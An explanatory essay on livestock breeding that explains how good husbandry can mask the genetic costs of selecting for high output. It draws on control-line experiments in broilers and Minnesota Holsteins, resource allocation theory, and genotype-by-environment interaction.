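# How husbandry hides the genetic costs of selecting livestock for high output

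## How good husbandry can hide a genetic decline

The Belgian Blue is a breed of beef cattle with very heavy muscles and little fat, and its cows seldom give birth unaided. Ten Napel and Bonekamp (2024), in *Tweede evaluatie voortgang Plan van Aanpak*, an evaluation for the Dutch agriculture ministry, estimated that in 2014 85 to 90% of cows in this breed and a similar one, the Improved Red and White, calved by caesarean section. With a vet at hand, the breed turns feed into lean meat very well, but this performance may show little about the animal itself, because farmers have built the conditions around its weaknesses.

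The surgery is an example of husbandry compensation, which means using feeding, housing, medicine, surgery or labour to keep an animal performing despite an inherited weakness. Antibiotics, cooling fans and carefully rationed feed can serve the same purpose. Farmers usually have good reasons to provide such support, and the animals are often better off for it. The problem arises in the next generation, because breeders choose the parents from farm records that reflect the combined effects of the animal and its support.

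### Selection and what it passes on

Selection means deciding which animals become parents. An animal's phenotype is what a breeder can observe, such as its milk yield or whether it falls ill, and it depends on both genes and environment. An animal's breeding value is the part of its merit that it passes on. Breeders can't observe this directly, so they estimate it from the animal's own records, its relatives' records and its DNA.

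How well the phenotype reflects the breeding value depends on the trait's heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that is due to differences in breeding value. It is calculated as $h^2 = \sigma^2_A / \sigma^2_P$, where $\sigma^2_A$ is the variance of breeding values and $\sigma^2_P$ is the variance of phenotypes. Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch platform that hosts a textbook on animal breeding, gives the example of a heritability of 0.3, where 30% of the observed variation comes from additive genetic differences, the kind that parents transmit. If both parents weigh 50 kg more than the herd average at one year old, and heritability is 0.3, their offspring will on average weigh about 15 kg more than the herd average at that age (0.3 × 50). The other 35 kg came from feed, care and luck, which the calves do not inherit.

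Selection on one trait also moves others. The genetic correlation between two traits, which runs from -1 to +1, measures how far the same genes affect both. In US dairy cattle, for example, *Genetic Evaluations of Stillbirth for Five United States Dairy Breeds* cites a genetic correlation of 0.67 between calving ease and stillbirth, taken as traits of the calf. Stillbirths among Brown Swiss heifers fell by about 0.16 percentage points per birth year of the sires, and the explanation on offer is that breeders had been selecting for easier calving. (Farmers may also simply have been mating their heifers to easy-calving bulls, which would lower stillbirths too.)

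That side effect was welcome, but the same mechanism can also produce harmful ones. If some of the genes that raise output also raise the risk of lameness, selection for output will produce lamer animals even if no breeder selects for lameness. Past breeding goals centred on growth and neglected fertility, health and welfare, according to van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021) in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare*.

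### The accounting identity

The basic model of animal breeding, as *The Basic Genetic Model* sets it out, is

$$P = \mu + A + E$$

where $P$ is an animal's phenotype, $\mu$ the population mean, $A$ its breeding value and $E$ everything the environment added or took away. Average this over all the animals born in one year, do the same for a later year, and subtract. The constant $\mu$ drops out and leaves

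$$\Delta P = \Delta A + \Delta E$$

or, in words, change in phenotype = genetic change + environmental change. The genetic term is the genetic trend, the change over the years in a population's average breeding value with changes in husbandry removed. The equation is true by bookkeeping, because $E$ is by definition whatever the breeding values leave over. It therefore can't reveal anything by itself. A farmer who knows only $\Delta P$ has one equation and two unknowns.

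In a hypothetical dairy population, 12% of cows are lame. Each year, selection for milk adds 0.5 percentage points of lameness through the genes, while better flooring, hoof trimming and treatment remove 0.5 points. Lameness stays at 12% for 20 years, so nobody looking at the records would suspect a problem. In that time, however, the genetic trend has added 10 points and husbandry has removed 10. If the farms went back to the care of 20 years ago, the 10 points that had built up slowly would appear all at once, and lameness would rise to 22%.

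To split a real record, breeders can use pedigrees to estimate $\Delta A$ independently of the record's own trend. Through artificial insemination, one bull can have daughters in many herds over several years, so daughters of older and younger bulls often live in the same herd in the same season, with the same feed and care. A consistent difference between them therefore reflects their parents, and a statistical model can link such comparisons across decades.

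Livestock performance can improve for years with little or no detectable genetic gain. *Population Genetic Features of Calving Interval of Holstein-Friesian Cows Bred in Hungary* reports that the calving interval, the number of days from one calving to the next, fell by 1.80 days a year, while the population's average breeding value fell by only 0.09 days a year. The remaining 1.71 days, or 95% of the improvement, is left to the environment. Among Brazilian Nelore beef cattle, weight after the yearling stage rose by 3.9 kg a year, but *Genetic evaluation of growth and reproductive traits in Nelore cattle* found a genetic trend of -0.57 kg a year, which is not statistically different from zero.

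These splits are estimates that depend on the model used, and some are fragile. In the Hungarian data, a cruder method that regressed results on the sires' birth year gave a genetic fall of 4.94 days a year. If that held for the whole population, husbandry would have been lengthening the interval by about three days a year, the opposite of the conclusion above. The method that uses the full pedigree gave 0.31 days for the sires and is the better guide.

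The identity can also hide the contribution of husbandry. Groen Kennisnet's *Results obtained in cattle breeding* (2024) shows that Dutch black-and-white cows gave about 2,000 kg more milk in 2022 than in 1995, and that their estimated genetic potential also rose by about 2,000 kg. Subtracting the genetic gain from the total leaves nothing for the environment. Yet farmers had improved the diet and brought in free stalls and automatic milking, and the textbook concludes that feeding, housing and management supported the genetic gain. Both can be true because more milk takes more energy from feed. As Rauw and Gomez-Raya (2015) point out in *Genotype by environment interaction and breeding for robustness in livestock*, an animal selected for higher production reaches its potential only where the resources are available. The whole 2,000 kg counts as genetic, but on a poor diet much of it might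 not appear. Adding genetic and environmental effects works only if a given change in care has the same effect on every genotype. Where it doesn't, each genotype needs its own curve across environments (its reaction norm).

### Three ways of hiding

Good husbandry can offset a genetic decline in the average, stop a weakness from showing, or alter the record that breeders use. These effects leave breeders with different amounts of information.

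In the lameness example, husbandry offset the decline in the average. Some cows are still lame and some are not, and the lame ones still tend to have lame daughters, so a breeder who recorded lameness and estimated breeding values for it would find the decline. It stays hidden because the average looks fine and nobody feels the need to look. In dairy cattle, relying on management to offset genetic decline was close to a deliberate policy. Butler and Moore (2018), in *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions*, write that breeders at the time believed selection for milk would go faster if they ignored everything else, and that better management would make up for any loss of genetic merit for fertility. They judge the first belief true and the second, in hindsight, false, because management did not keep up and both genetic merit for fertility and actual fertility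 fell markedly.

The Belgian Blue shows how support can stop a weakness from appearing. *Birth delivery method affects expression of immune genes* notes that vets commonly perform planned caesareans early in labour, without attempting a natural birth. Nobody then finds out which cows could have calved alone. Coopman, Gengler and colleagues, in *Comparison of external morphological traits of newborns to inner morphological traits*, called the operation the only means to successful calving in the breed and concluded that there are no calving-ease scores to select on. "Only" is a little strong, since 10 to 15% of the Dutch cows managed without it in 2014. In the earlier arithmetic, if every cow has the same calving score, no parent is better than average on that score, so selecting on it achieves 0.3 times zero, which is nothing. Genetic differences still exist, as Ten Napel and Bonekamp put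 the heritability of internal pelvic height and width at 30 to 37%, but breeders can't see them in the calving record and have to measure something else.

Surgery of this kind also weakens natural selection against difficult calving, an effect geneticists call relaxed selection. Without help, a cow that cannot deliver her calf is likely to die or lose it, and so fail to pass on her genes. Surgery lets such animals survive and breed. The history of the Belgian Blue, whose shape comes from an inherited condition called double muscling, is consistent with this. Fiems (2012) writes in *Double Muscling in Cattle* that people had reported the condition for more than a century, but that farmers exploited it fully only after the Second World War, when anaesthesia, antibiotics and new surgical methods became available.

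Altering the record is harder to notice, because farms still collect the figures and the animals still seem to differ. High-yielding dairy cows often show heat only weakly, and staff in big herds miss it. Many farms therefore use hormone injections to time ovulation and inseminate on a fixed day, whether or not the cow has shown heat. About 30% of Canadian producers do this, according to *Potential effects of hormonal synchronized breeding on genetic evaluations of fertility traits* (Oliveira Junior, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2021). One standard fertility record is the number of days from calving to first insemination. In an untreated cow, this partly reflects how soon she started cycling again and how clearly she showed heat, but in a treated cow it mostly reflects the farm's schedule. A cow with poor fertility can therefore end up with the same figure as a cow with good fertility, and their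 sires get the same credit.

The size of this effect is uncertain. In *Effect of synchronized breeding on genetic evaluations of fertility traits* (2021), dairy geneticists used 270,434 records from 192,539 animals to rank bulls twice, once using only daughters inseminated at a set time after hormone treatment and once using only daughters inseminated after someone had seen them in heat. The two rankings differed greatly for all the traits tested. Adding the farm's insemination method to the statistical model, an obvious correction, barely changed the rankings. Some of the difference may be noise, because splitting the data leaves each bull with fewer daughters in each ranking, and two noisy rankings will disagree even if hormones don't distort the records. The researchers wanted the comparison repeated on bulls with highly reliable breeding values before anyone treated the bias as confirmed.

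### Telling a genetic cause from bad conditions

A problem that husbandry relieves is not necessarily genetic. Crowding, early weaning and poor hygiene can make genetically sound animals ill, and drugs or veterinary care can hide the effects of poor conditions just as they can hide those of poor genes. A worsening record does not prove a genetic decline either. Milk yield in a flock of Akkaraman sheep in Türkiye fell by 4.66 kg a year between 2012 and 2023, and *Long-term phenotypic selection of Akkaraman sheep to establish a sustainable dairy population* attributes this to factors such as drought and feed supply.

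Withdrawing the support does not settle the matter. We can imagine two histories for the hypothetical herd, both with a control line, a population left without selection since year 0. Selection added the 10 points of lameness in one history, while in the other the genes never changed and growing crowding added them.

| Hypothetical lameness in year 20 | With the improved care | Care withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
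| Genetic cause: selected line | 12% | 22% |
| Genetic cause: control line | 2% | 12% |
| Crowding: selected line | 12% | 22% |
| Crowding: control line | 12% | 22% |

The selected line gives the same two numbers in both histories. A farmer who owns only that line and stops the extra care sees lameness rise by 10 points either way and learns nothing about the cause. The farmer would need a control line in the same barn to distinguish the two histories. In practice, this comparison is seldom possible when, for instance, a government bans a drug, because few commercial farms keep an unselected population alongside the commercial one.

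Fiems describes an experiment in which half of a group of double-muscled Piedmontese bulls on fully slatted floors showed signs of lameness before slaughter. An inherited weakness is plausible because double-muscled cattle carry more weight on smaller bones, but concrete slats also cause more hoof lesions than other floors do. Without ordinary bulls on the same slats and double-muscled bulls on straw for comparison, we can't tell how much of the lameness is due to genotype.

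Testing for a genetic cause means comparing genotypes in the same conditions, both with the support and without it. Poultry researchers have compared genotypes in the same conditions many times. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* reports that broilers selected for fast growth produced fewer antibodies against injected sheep blood cells than birds from a low-weight line and a randombred control line. Butler and Moore report a more closely matched comparison in dairy cows. At Moorepark, an Irish research station, scientists assembled two groups with similar genetic merit for milk, body weight and actual yield, but with good or poor genetic merit for fertility. In the poor group, 36% of recorded heats were either silent (ovulation without visible behaviour) or occurred without ovulation, against 2% in the good group. Because the two groups gave similar amounts of milk,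 the burden of producing it cannot explain the difference.

Comparing genotypes only under full support can still mislead, because support may shrink or even reverse the difference between them. Fiems cites a trial in which double-muscled Charolais bulls needed less feed per kilogram of growth than ordinary Charolais and Friesian bulls when all of them could eat as much as they wanted. At 75% of that amount, the double-muscled bulls needed more, so which animal was more efficient depended on the feeding level. Butler and Moore likewise leave open whether the differences in the Irish comparison would hold in confinement herds, which rely on hormone treatment.

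Control lines cost money to keep and earn little. Natural selection also continues to act on them, so after some decades a gap between the lines may partly come from the control line getting worse. An old line may also do badly on a modern diet for reasons unrelated to the trait under study, which is a good reason to feed both lines both diets.

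## What selection for output costs the animal, and why

Researchers have kept a few control lines going for decades despite the expense. Two of them, one of chickens and one of dairy cows, provide the most direct evidence of how selection for output has changed the animal.

### Broilers of 1957 and 2001

Havenstein, Ferket and Qureshi (2003), in *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 versus 2001 broilers*, raised two strains of broilers, or meat chickens. One was a randomly bred control strain from 1957, and the other was the Ross 308, a commercial strain from 2001. Birds of each strain got either a diet typical of 1957, fed as loose mash, or one typical of 2001, fed mostly as pellets. The table gives their average weight at 42 days and, in brackets, the kilograms of feed they needed per kilogram of growth.

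| | 1957 diet | 2001 diet |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 strain | 539 g (2.34) | 578 g (2.14) |
| 2001 strain | 2,126 g (1.92) | 2,672 g (1.62) |

The new strain on the 2001 diet weighs 2,133 g more than the old strain on the 1957 diet. Changing only the strain adds 1,587 g on the 1957 diet (74% of the total gain) and 2,094 g on the 2001 diet (98%). The average of the two, 86%, is a fair estimate of the genetic share, which leaves 14% for feed. This agrees with the 85 to 90% from an earlier comparison cited in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998). In a Canadian trial summarised in Groen Kennisnet's *Results obtained in broiler production* (2024), every strain ate the same modern diet, and growth still rose by over 400% between the 1957 strain and the 2005 strain.

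The averaging hides how much more the chicken's weight depends on good feed after selection. The better diet added 39 g to the old strain and 546 g to the new one. On 1957 feed, the new strain weighs a fifth less than it does on the better diet, while the old strain weighs only 7% less.

Few birds of either strain died in the 2003 trial, but mortality in the old strain was about half that in the new one. The gap was wider in an earlier trial by the same group. *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 vs 1991 broilers* (Havenstein, Ferket and colleagues, 1994) compared the same old strain, used as a control, with a commercial strain from 1991. Rauw and colleagues report that 9.7% of the commercial birds had died by 42 days, against 2.2% of the controls. Most of the later deaths in the commercial strain involved sudden death, leg problems or ascites, a build-up of fluid in the belly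 that accompanies heart failure. Tibial dyschondroplasia, in which cartilage at the top of the shinbone fails to turn into bone, affected 47.5% of the commercial birds and 1.2% of the controls.

The 1991 birds did not descend from the control strain, so part of the gap may have existed before 1957. The gap was smaller in the later trial, run ten years after the first. Breeders may have made the birds sturdier in that time, but differences in housing, hygiene and chance could also explain the change.

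### The Minnesota Holsteins

The dairy experiment is better controlled, because both lines came from the same stock. In 1964 the University of Minnesota began breeding two lines of Holsteins, the black-and-white breed that dominates US dairying. *Health Care Requirements of Dairy Cattle. I. Response to Milk Yield Selection*, by Hansen, Young and colleagues, describes the method. The researchers paired 66 females by sire to form two matching groups. They mated one group and its descendants to the bulls with the highest genetic merit for milk, and the other to bulls that had been average in 1964. Otherwise they managed all the cows identically.

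Over the next 40 years, the control line's milk yield and fertility did not change. The selected line changed as the national herd did, according to *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*. Nationally, annual yield rose from 6,309 to 11,324 kg, and cows in 2004 took about 30 days longer to conceive than cows in 1964. Worse conditions cannot explain the selected line's loss of fertility, because the controls lived in the same conditions and kept their fertility.

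Jones, Hansen and Chester-Jones (1994), in *Response of Health Care to Selection for Milk Yield of Dairy Cattle*, added up spending on vets, drugs, health supplies and labour for 236 selected and 227 control cows in the university's herd, born between 1975 and 1990. A selected cow cost $28.22 more than a control cow in her first lactation, and $49.44 more per lactation when later lactations were included. Mastitis, an infection of the udder, accounted for most of the difference.

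In effect, the experiment put a price on husbandry compensation, and the price was low. Rauw and colleagues cite a 1988 comparison in which Holsteins selected for milk gave 9,878 kg per lactation and unselected ones 7,402 kg. At a gap of that size, $49.44 comes to about two cents for each extra kilogram of milk. A farmer who saw both figures would have carried on selecting. (The bills leave out lost milk, early culling and whatever the cow felt.)

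Most of the spending fell in the first 20 days after calving, when a cow's milk yield rises faster than her appetite. Heifers and dry cows, which give no milk, cost about the same in both lines. Over the 16 years, the selected cows' bills rose faster than the controls' for reproduction, digestion and ketosis, a disorder that arises when a cow burns too much body fat, but not for mastitis. The rising bills for ketosis and fertility seem to reflect the strain of heavy production, while mastitis may have a different cause.

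Later work on the same herd supports that suspicion. *Host- and genotype-specific transcriptomic responses to Mycoplasma bovis infection* reviews studies in which researchers put *E. coli* bacteria into the udders of both types, and the unselected cows ended up with fewer bacteria in their milk. The University of Minnesota's *Unique herd of U of M Holsteins can help reduce mastitis* (2023) reports that when blood samples were exposed to components of such bacteria, cells from modern Holsteins released less of a protein that helps start inflammation than cells from unselected cows. Cells in a blood sample no longer compete with the udder for energy, so the difference probably lies in the cells themselves.

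Some health measures favour modern cows over the old line. In *Dairy Wellness Traits from genomic testing with a control Holstein cow population*, Heins, Pereira and colleagues compared 45 cows from the old line (the controls) with 64 modern ones on pasture. The controls scored better on DNA-based predictions for mastitis, lameness and displaced stomach, but slightly worse for ketosis. Their milk also had a higher somatic cell score (3.2 against 2.5), which usually indicates more udder infection. But the controls gave 4,114 kg of milk in their first lactation, against 6,563 kg for the modern cows, so their score may be higher simply because the cells were diluted in less milk.

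### The wider evidence

Rauw and colleagues drew on more than 100 publications on broilers, turkeys, pigs and dairy cattle, which give a better idea of how general the costs are than two well-documented lines can. The clearest results came from poultry. In a natural outbreak of erysipelas, a bacterial disease, 11.8% of turkeys selected for weight died, against 1.6% of controls. Hens from a broiler line selected for high weight laid more eggs than hens from a low-weight line, but 17.1% of their eggs were defective, against 2.4% in the low-weight line.

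The results for pigs were more mixed. Among boars selected for lean growth, 41.5% had weak hind legs, against 28.1% of unselected boars, but the effect was smaller in young females, and another selection experiment found no significant effect on front-leg soundness in females and castrated males. Records can also leave out affected animals. In one analysis of sows, fast growth and leanness had no clear genetic link with slow rebreeding when the researchers used only sows with a recorded interval. This excluded some sows that the farms had culled after they weaned a litter normally. When the researchers assumed that these sows had failed to come back into heat, the link became consistently unfavourable. Farmers cull sows for other reasons too, but this is probably a better assumption than the one implied by leaving them out.

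The evidence conflicts more clearly in dairy cattle. The smallest selection experiment, with 20 Holsteins, found the largest fertility gap, with selected cows taking 217 days from calving to conception and controls taking 74. In a Jersey experiment with 1,056 records, the figures were 110 and 99 days. A 16-year experiment with 625 Holstein records found no difference in the trend, although the selected cows gave about 2,200 kg more milk. Of six estimates of the genetic correlation between milk yield and mastitis in first lactation, five were between 0.21 and 0.51 and one was -0.40.

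Even a moderate correlation moves a population slowly. Breeders can predict the side effect of one generation of selection on trait 1 as

$$CR_2 = i \, h_1 \, h_2 \, r_g \, \sigma_{P2}$$

where $CR_2$ is the change in trait 2, $i$ is how far the chosen parents stand above the average in standard deviations, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the square roots of the two heritabilities, $r_g$ is the genetic correlation and $\sigma_{P2}$ is the standard deviation of trait 2. For a hypothetical herd, take $i = 1$, heritabilities of 0.25 for milk and 0.04 for days to conception, a genetic correlation of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 40 days. The side effect is 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 40 = 1.6 days per generation. No farmer would notice that against a spread of 40 days, yet ten generations would add 16 days.

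Rauw and colleagues acknowledge that some of these correlations are weak. Sampling errors are large, and estimates differ between populations. Most of the dairy data come from working farms, where farmers may watch their best milkers more closely for heat, allow them more inseminations and cull them less readily. Rauw and colleagues also set out to collect undesirable effects, and they accept that desirable ones probably exist. Their review is good evidence that the costs are real and widespread, but not a reliable guide to their size in any given herd.

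An unfavourable correlation between output and fertility does not make a decline in fertility inevitable, because breeders can select for both. The US Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB) reports that US Holsteins needed 2.5 inseminations per conception in 2010 and 2.0 in 2020. Those figures are raw records, so better husbandry may explain some of the improvement.

### Sharing out a limited intake

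Resource allocation theory is the usual explanation for why milk, growth and health are opposed. In 1963 the geneticist Rendel suggested that two traits drawing on the same limited resources will tend to be negatively correlated, and Goddard and Beilharz developed the idea for farm animals in 1977.

An animal divides the energy and nutrients from its feed between the product, such as milk or muscle, and maintaining its body, fighting infection and reproducing. Energy and nutrients that go into milk are not available for an immune response, which can require a lot of energy. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* cites estimates that fever raises energy use by 7 to 15% for each degree Celsius, and an experiment in which house sparrows used 29% more energy at rest after an injection that provoked their immune cells. Most such measurements come from small birds and rodents,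 so the amount of energy a cow needs for an immune response is less certain.

Suppose a breeder selects on milk records. One cow takes in 125 units of energy and puts 40% into milk, and another takes in 100 units and puts in 50%. Both records show 50 units of milk, but the first cow has 75 units left for everything else and the second has 50. The breeder cannot tell the cows apart from these records, so selection favours both large appetites and large production shares.

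Animals can support higher output by eating more, but only up to a limit. In an experiment that Rauw and colleagues describe, researchers force-fed day-old chicks from lines selected for high and low body weight. The low-weight chicks could hold 150% more than they chose to eat, while the high-weight chicks could hold no more, which suggests that they were already eating until the gut was full. According to the textbook on Groen Kennisnet, cows can also draw on body fat until it runs out. In one selection experiment, the high-merit cows gave about 10% more milk than the controls over 26 weeks and were measurably thinner.

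*A resource allocation model describing consequences of artificial selection under metabolic stress* (Van der Waaij, 2004) turns the idea into a simulation. Each animal inherits a production potential, a capacity for intake and a way of dividing resources between production and "fitness", which here covers maintenance, health and reproduction. If the share for fitness falls below a threshold, the animal becomes less likely to reproduce and survive. The threshold is higher in a harsh environment. The budget below simplifies that structure and uses invented numbers. In this budget, the body needs 45% of intake on good feeding and 55% on poor feeding, where the animal must also cope with more cold, walking or disease.

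| Hypothetical animal | Feeding | Intake | Production | Left for the body | Body's need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected (40% to production) | Good | 100 | 40 | 60 | 45 |
| Selected (50%) | Good | 120 | 60 | 60 | 54 |
| Selected further (60%) | Good | 120 | 72 | 48 | 54 |
| Unselected (40%) | Poor | 80 | 32 | 48 | 44 |
| Selected (50%) | Poor | 80 | 40 | 40 | 44 |
| Selected further (60%) | Poor | 80 | 48 | 32 | 44 |

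On good feeding, the selected animal produces 50% more than the unselected one and has just as much left over. It eats enough extra to support the added production, so a farmer would see no drawback. On poor feeding, the same animal falls 4 units short. If selection continues after appetite has reached its limit, the animal falls 6 units short even on good feeding and 12 short on poor feeding. Production still rises with each step of selection on either diet, so a breeder who looked only at output would find nothing wrong.

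Van der Waaij simulated 40 generations of selection on observed production. Once intake became limiting, reproduction declined and the animals became more sensitive to their environment. The size of these effects depended on the environment and on how heritable the underlying components were. The correlations between traits also shifted from generation to generation, which fits a pattern in the dairy literature. Rauw and colleagues report that data from before 1970 show little or no association between milk yield and poor fertility, while studies after 1975 more often find an unfavourable one. Perhaps cows once had spare resources that later selection used up, although farming changed in many other ways over those years.

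*Interfacing mechanistic and breeding scheme simulation to predict selection response* reports a similar result from a more detailed simulation of dairy cows. When the simulated cows were bred under plentiful feed and then reared on limited feed, they gave more milk mostly by dividing their energy differently, and far fewer conceived. Both simulations assume the trade-off, so they can show its consequences but can't test whether it exists in real animals.

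### Testing the theory

Douhard, Douhard and colleagues (2021), in *How much energetic trade-offs limit selection?*, doubted that energy allocation matters so much for farm animals, since feed is usually plentiful and the limit is often the time an animal needs to eat and digest it. Douhard, Rupp and Gilbert (2022), in *Feed efficiency and resource allocation trade-offs*, describe how to check whether higher output takes energy away from an animal's upkeep. It does so only if upkeep falls as output rises. An animal can also produce more by eating more, with its upkeep unchanged, and upkeep may even rise with output because making more product takes more metabolic work. They used resting metabolic rate, the energy an animal burns at rest, as a stand-in for upkeep.

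They then surveyed studies comparing high- and low-yielding breeds or lines that could eat freely. Only a few, mainly of growing poultry, found that the high-yielding animals had lower upkeep, as the trade-off requires. Among females producing young or milk, higher output often went with a higher resting metabolic rate.

Selection for feed efficiency is a harder test of the theory, because the breeder wants the same product from less feed and the animal must use less energy on something else. In these selection experiments, more efficient lines generally had lower resting metabolic rates, so they used less energy on upkeep. According to the theory, their health or fertility should have suffered, but the survey found little evidence of harm to immunity, survival of newborns, sperm, litter size or milk output. *How much energetic trade-offs limit selection?* likewise reports no harm to survival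 or later reproduction.

The same group looked for the trade-off directly in Romane sheep. They infected lambs from efficient and inefficient lines with *Haemonchus contortus*, a stomach worm. The efficient lambs stayed more efficient during the infection and resisted the worm as well as the inefficient lambs did. In a separate trial with lines selected for high and low resistance to the worm, the resistant lambs ate less while infected and were more efficient, the opposite of a trade-off. When the researchers later reinfected ewes from these two lines around their first lambing and fed them less protein, both lines lost similar amounts of weight.

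These results are evidence against the simple version of the theory, but weaker evidence than they seem. Most of the studies measured young adults, while the harm from putting too little energy into maintenance might take years to appear. Many also let the animals eat freely, when, according to the budget above, the harm should be smallest. And resting metabolic rate is an imperfect measure of maintenance because it includes some of the energy used to digest feed and make the product.

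Resource allocation theory can explain almost any outcome after the fact, because under it an animal under pressure can eat more, burn fat, stay smaller or put less energy into its defences. To predict an outcome, a breeder would have to know which of these the animal will do, and Douhard and colleagues conclude that breeders cannot work this out from the energy framework alone. They suggest also looking at other mechanisms, such as the signals by which cells sense nutrients. The theory is still a sensible explanation for the thin, infertile cow in early lactation, but it lacks support as a general law that every gain in output must reduce health.

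### Costs that more feed would not cover

Some of the harms have little to do with energy. Male turkeys selected for muscle became so heavy that they injured the hens' backs when mating, so breeders switched those lines entirely to artificial insemination. That relaxed natural selection against heavy males and let breeders keep increasing their weight. In broilers with ascites, the scarce resource seems to be oxygen. Fast growth requires more of it, but the heart and lungs of selected birds now make up a smaller share of body weight. Farmers once saw the disease mainly at high altitude, but since about 1980 it has also appeared at sea level. A richer diet would make such a bird grow faster and need still more oxygen.

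Single genes can do similar damage. The myostatin gene underlies the double muscling of the Belgian Blue and produces both the valuable carcass and the difficult birth. Geneticists call this pleiotropy, and a breeder cannot keep one effect and discard the other. In other cases, a harmful variant sits close to a useful one on the same chromosome and spreads with it. Breeders have some hope of separating the two, because the link can break when chromosomes exchange pieces.

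Selection for milk yield may also have weakened the Holstein's immune system. Modern Holsteins have less genetic variety than the unselected Minnesota controls in the part of the genome that helps immune cells recognise invaders, according to *Host- and genotype-specific transcriptomic responses to Mycoplasma bovis infection*. This loss may explain their weaker response to bacteria, but that is still a hypothesis. If it does, better feeding may keep a cow fertile and in good condition without restoring her resistance to mastitis, and the farm will still need clean bedding and antibiotics to control the disease.

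## Why selection in good conditions can make animals more sensitive to bad ones

The broilers of 2001 gained far more weight from a better diet than those of 1957 did. If we plot each strain's weight against the quality of its diet, we get one nearly flat line and one steep one. Each line is the strain's reaction norm, its performance across a range of environments. When the line is straight, it follows

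$$\text{performance} = \text{level} + \text{slope} \times \text{environment}$$

Researchers describe the environment with a number that is zero in average conditions, positive in better ones and negative in worse ones. A genotype's level is its performance in average conditions, and its slope is its environmental sensitivity. Farms have no natural quality score, so researchers often use the average performance of all the animals on a farm to measure the environment. Because one animal can't live in several herds at once, they estimate a sire's slope from offspring spread over many herds.

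In the equation, a good farm's environment is a positive number, so a steep slope raises an animal's record there, but the same slope lowers the record on a bad farm, where the number is negative. A breeder who picks the animals with the best records on good farms will therefore tend to pick steep slopes along with high levels, and can't tell from the records how much of each the chosen animals have.

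### Two lines that cross

Suppose genotype A produces 100 + 20x and genotype B produces 95 + 5x, where x is the environment.

| Hypothetical genotype | Bad year (x = -1) | Average year (x = 0) | Good year (x = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| B | 90 | 95 | 100 |

The lines cross at x = -1/3, and below that point B is the better animal. Geneticists call this change of order reranking. If a share p of years are bad and the rest are good, A averages 120 - 40p and B averages 100 - 10p, so B has the higher average only if more than two years in three are bad. If the bad years were twice as bad (x = -2), A would fall to 60 and B to 85 in those years, and B would have the higher average if more than about 44% of years were bad. A farmer who expects one bad year in ten would still average more with A in either case.

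Averages matter less if animals suffer below some threshold. Suppose an animal producing less than 85 is ill or starving. A falls below 85 when x is under -0.75, but B does so only when x is under -2. Kolmodin and Bijma (2004) showed in *Response to mass selection when the genotype by environment interaction is modelled* that, to keep as few animals as possible below such a threshold, a breeder should select for performance in the environment where the average animal just reaches it, even if most animals never experience conditions that bad.

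### Hammond against Falconer

In 1947 the animal scientist John Hammond recommended selecting animals in the conditions that let them show a trait most fully. He argued that once breeders had developed the trait there, they could use it elsewhere. *The Inheritance of Productivity in Farm Live Stock* gives a practical reason for doing this with beef cattle, which is that on poor feed a breeder can't distinguish an animal with poor genes from one with good genes that never got enough to eat. It also notes that the best beef breeds came from well-fed areas, and that herds on poor range degenerated without fresh breeding stock from those areas. This evidence is weaker, because cattle on poor range would look worse even if their genes had not changed.

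The geneticist D. S. Falconer replied in 1952 that good growth in one environment might depend on different genes from good growth in another. He explained in *Selection of mice for growth on high and low planes of nutrition* (Falconer 1960) that a breeder can treat growth on rich feed and growth on poor feed as two genetically correlated traits. Selecting for growth on rich feed then improves growth on poor feed only indirectly, just as selecting for milk changes fertility.

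Let B be the environment where the breeder selects and C the commercial farms where the offspring will live. Selecting in C gives a direct response there of $i_C h_C \sigma_{A,C}$ per generation. Selecting in B gives an indirect response in C of $r_g i_B h_B \sigma_{A,C}$. Dividing the second by the first leaves

$$\frac{\text{indirect response}}{\text{direct response}} = r_g \times \frac{i_B h_B}{i_C h_C}$$

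where $r_g$ is the genetic correlation between performance in B and in C. As in the earlier formula for side effects, $i$ is the selection intensity and $h$ the square root of the heritability, here in the environment that the subscript names. The standard deviation of breeding values in C, $\sigma_{A,C}$, cancels out.

If the heritability were 0.36 in good conditions and 0.16 on commercial farms, $h$ would be 0.6 and 0.4. With equal intensities, the ratio would be 1.5 times $r_g$. Hammond's advice would then give faster progress on the commercial farms if the genetic correlation were above 0.67, and Falconer's would if it were below that. If good facilities also let the breeder select harder, say with an intensity of 2.0 instead of 1.6, the break-even correlation would fall to 0.53. Pig and poultry companies face this choice in practice, because they select parents in clean, closely guarded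 herds and flocks for use on dirtier farms.

Kolmodin and Bijma found that neither rule always holds. If heritability is the same in every environment, it is best to select in the one where the offspring will live. If heritability varies, the best environment shifts, but not necessarily to the one with the highest heritability. Their result applies to selection for a single trait using each animal's own records, which is simpler than most modern breeding.

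### The Jinks-Connolly rule

The slope can get steeper even when progress on commercial farms is faster, because the animals may improve in bad conditions but improve even more in good ones. In 1973 the geneticists Jinks and Connolly proposed that selecting for high performance in a good environment, or for low performance in a bad one, increases sensitivity and so makes the slope steeper, while selecting for high performance in a bad environment, or for low performance in a good one, reduces sensitivity.

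Jinks and Pooni, in *Determination of the environmental sensitivity of selection lines*, tested this on 81 inbred lines of a tobacco species grown in 15 environments. The tall plants they chose in the best environment were more sensitive to the environment than those they chose in the poorest, and those they chose in an average environment were in between.

*Selection in different environments* (Falconer, 1990) reviewed seven experiments on a fungus, mice, pigs and flour beetles, in which 30 of 42 selected lines followed the rule. Errors in measuring the starting sensitivity might explain the 12 exceptions, but some could be real. Selection for high performance in the bad environment reduces sensitivity only if it improves performance there by more than it does in the good environment. If breeding values vary 1.5 times as much in the good environment, even selection in the bad one increases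 sensitivity whenever the genetic correlation between performance in the two exceeds 0.67 (1 ÷ 1.5).

A weaker version of the rule held in all 21 comparisons. Sensitivity was lower when selection and environment pushed the trait in opposite directions than when they pushed it the same way. This follows whenever direct responses are, taken together, larger than indirect ones. The consistency is good evidence that breeders usually get what they select for in the place where they select for it.

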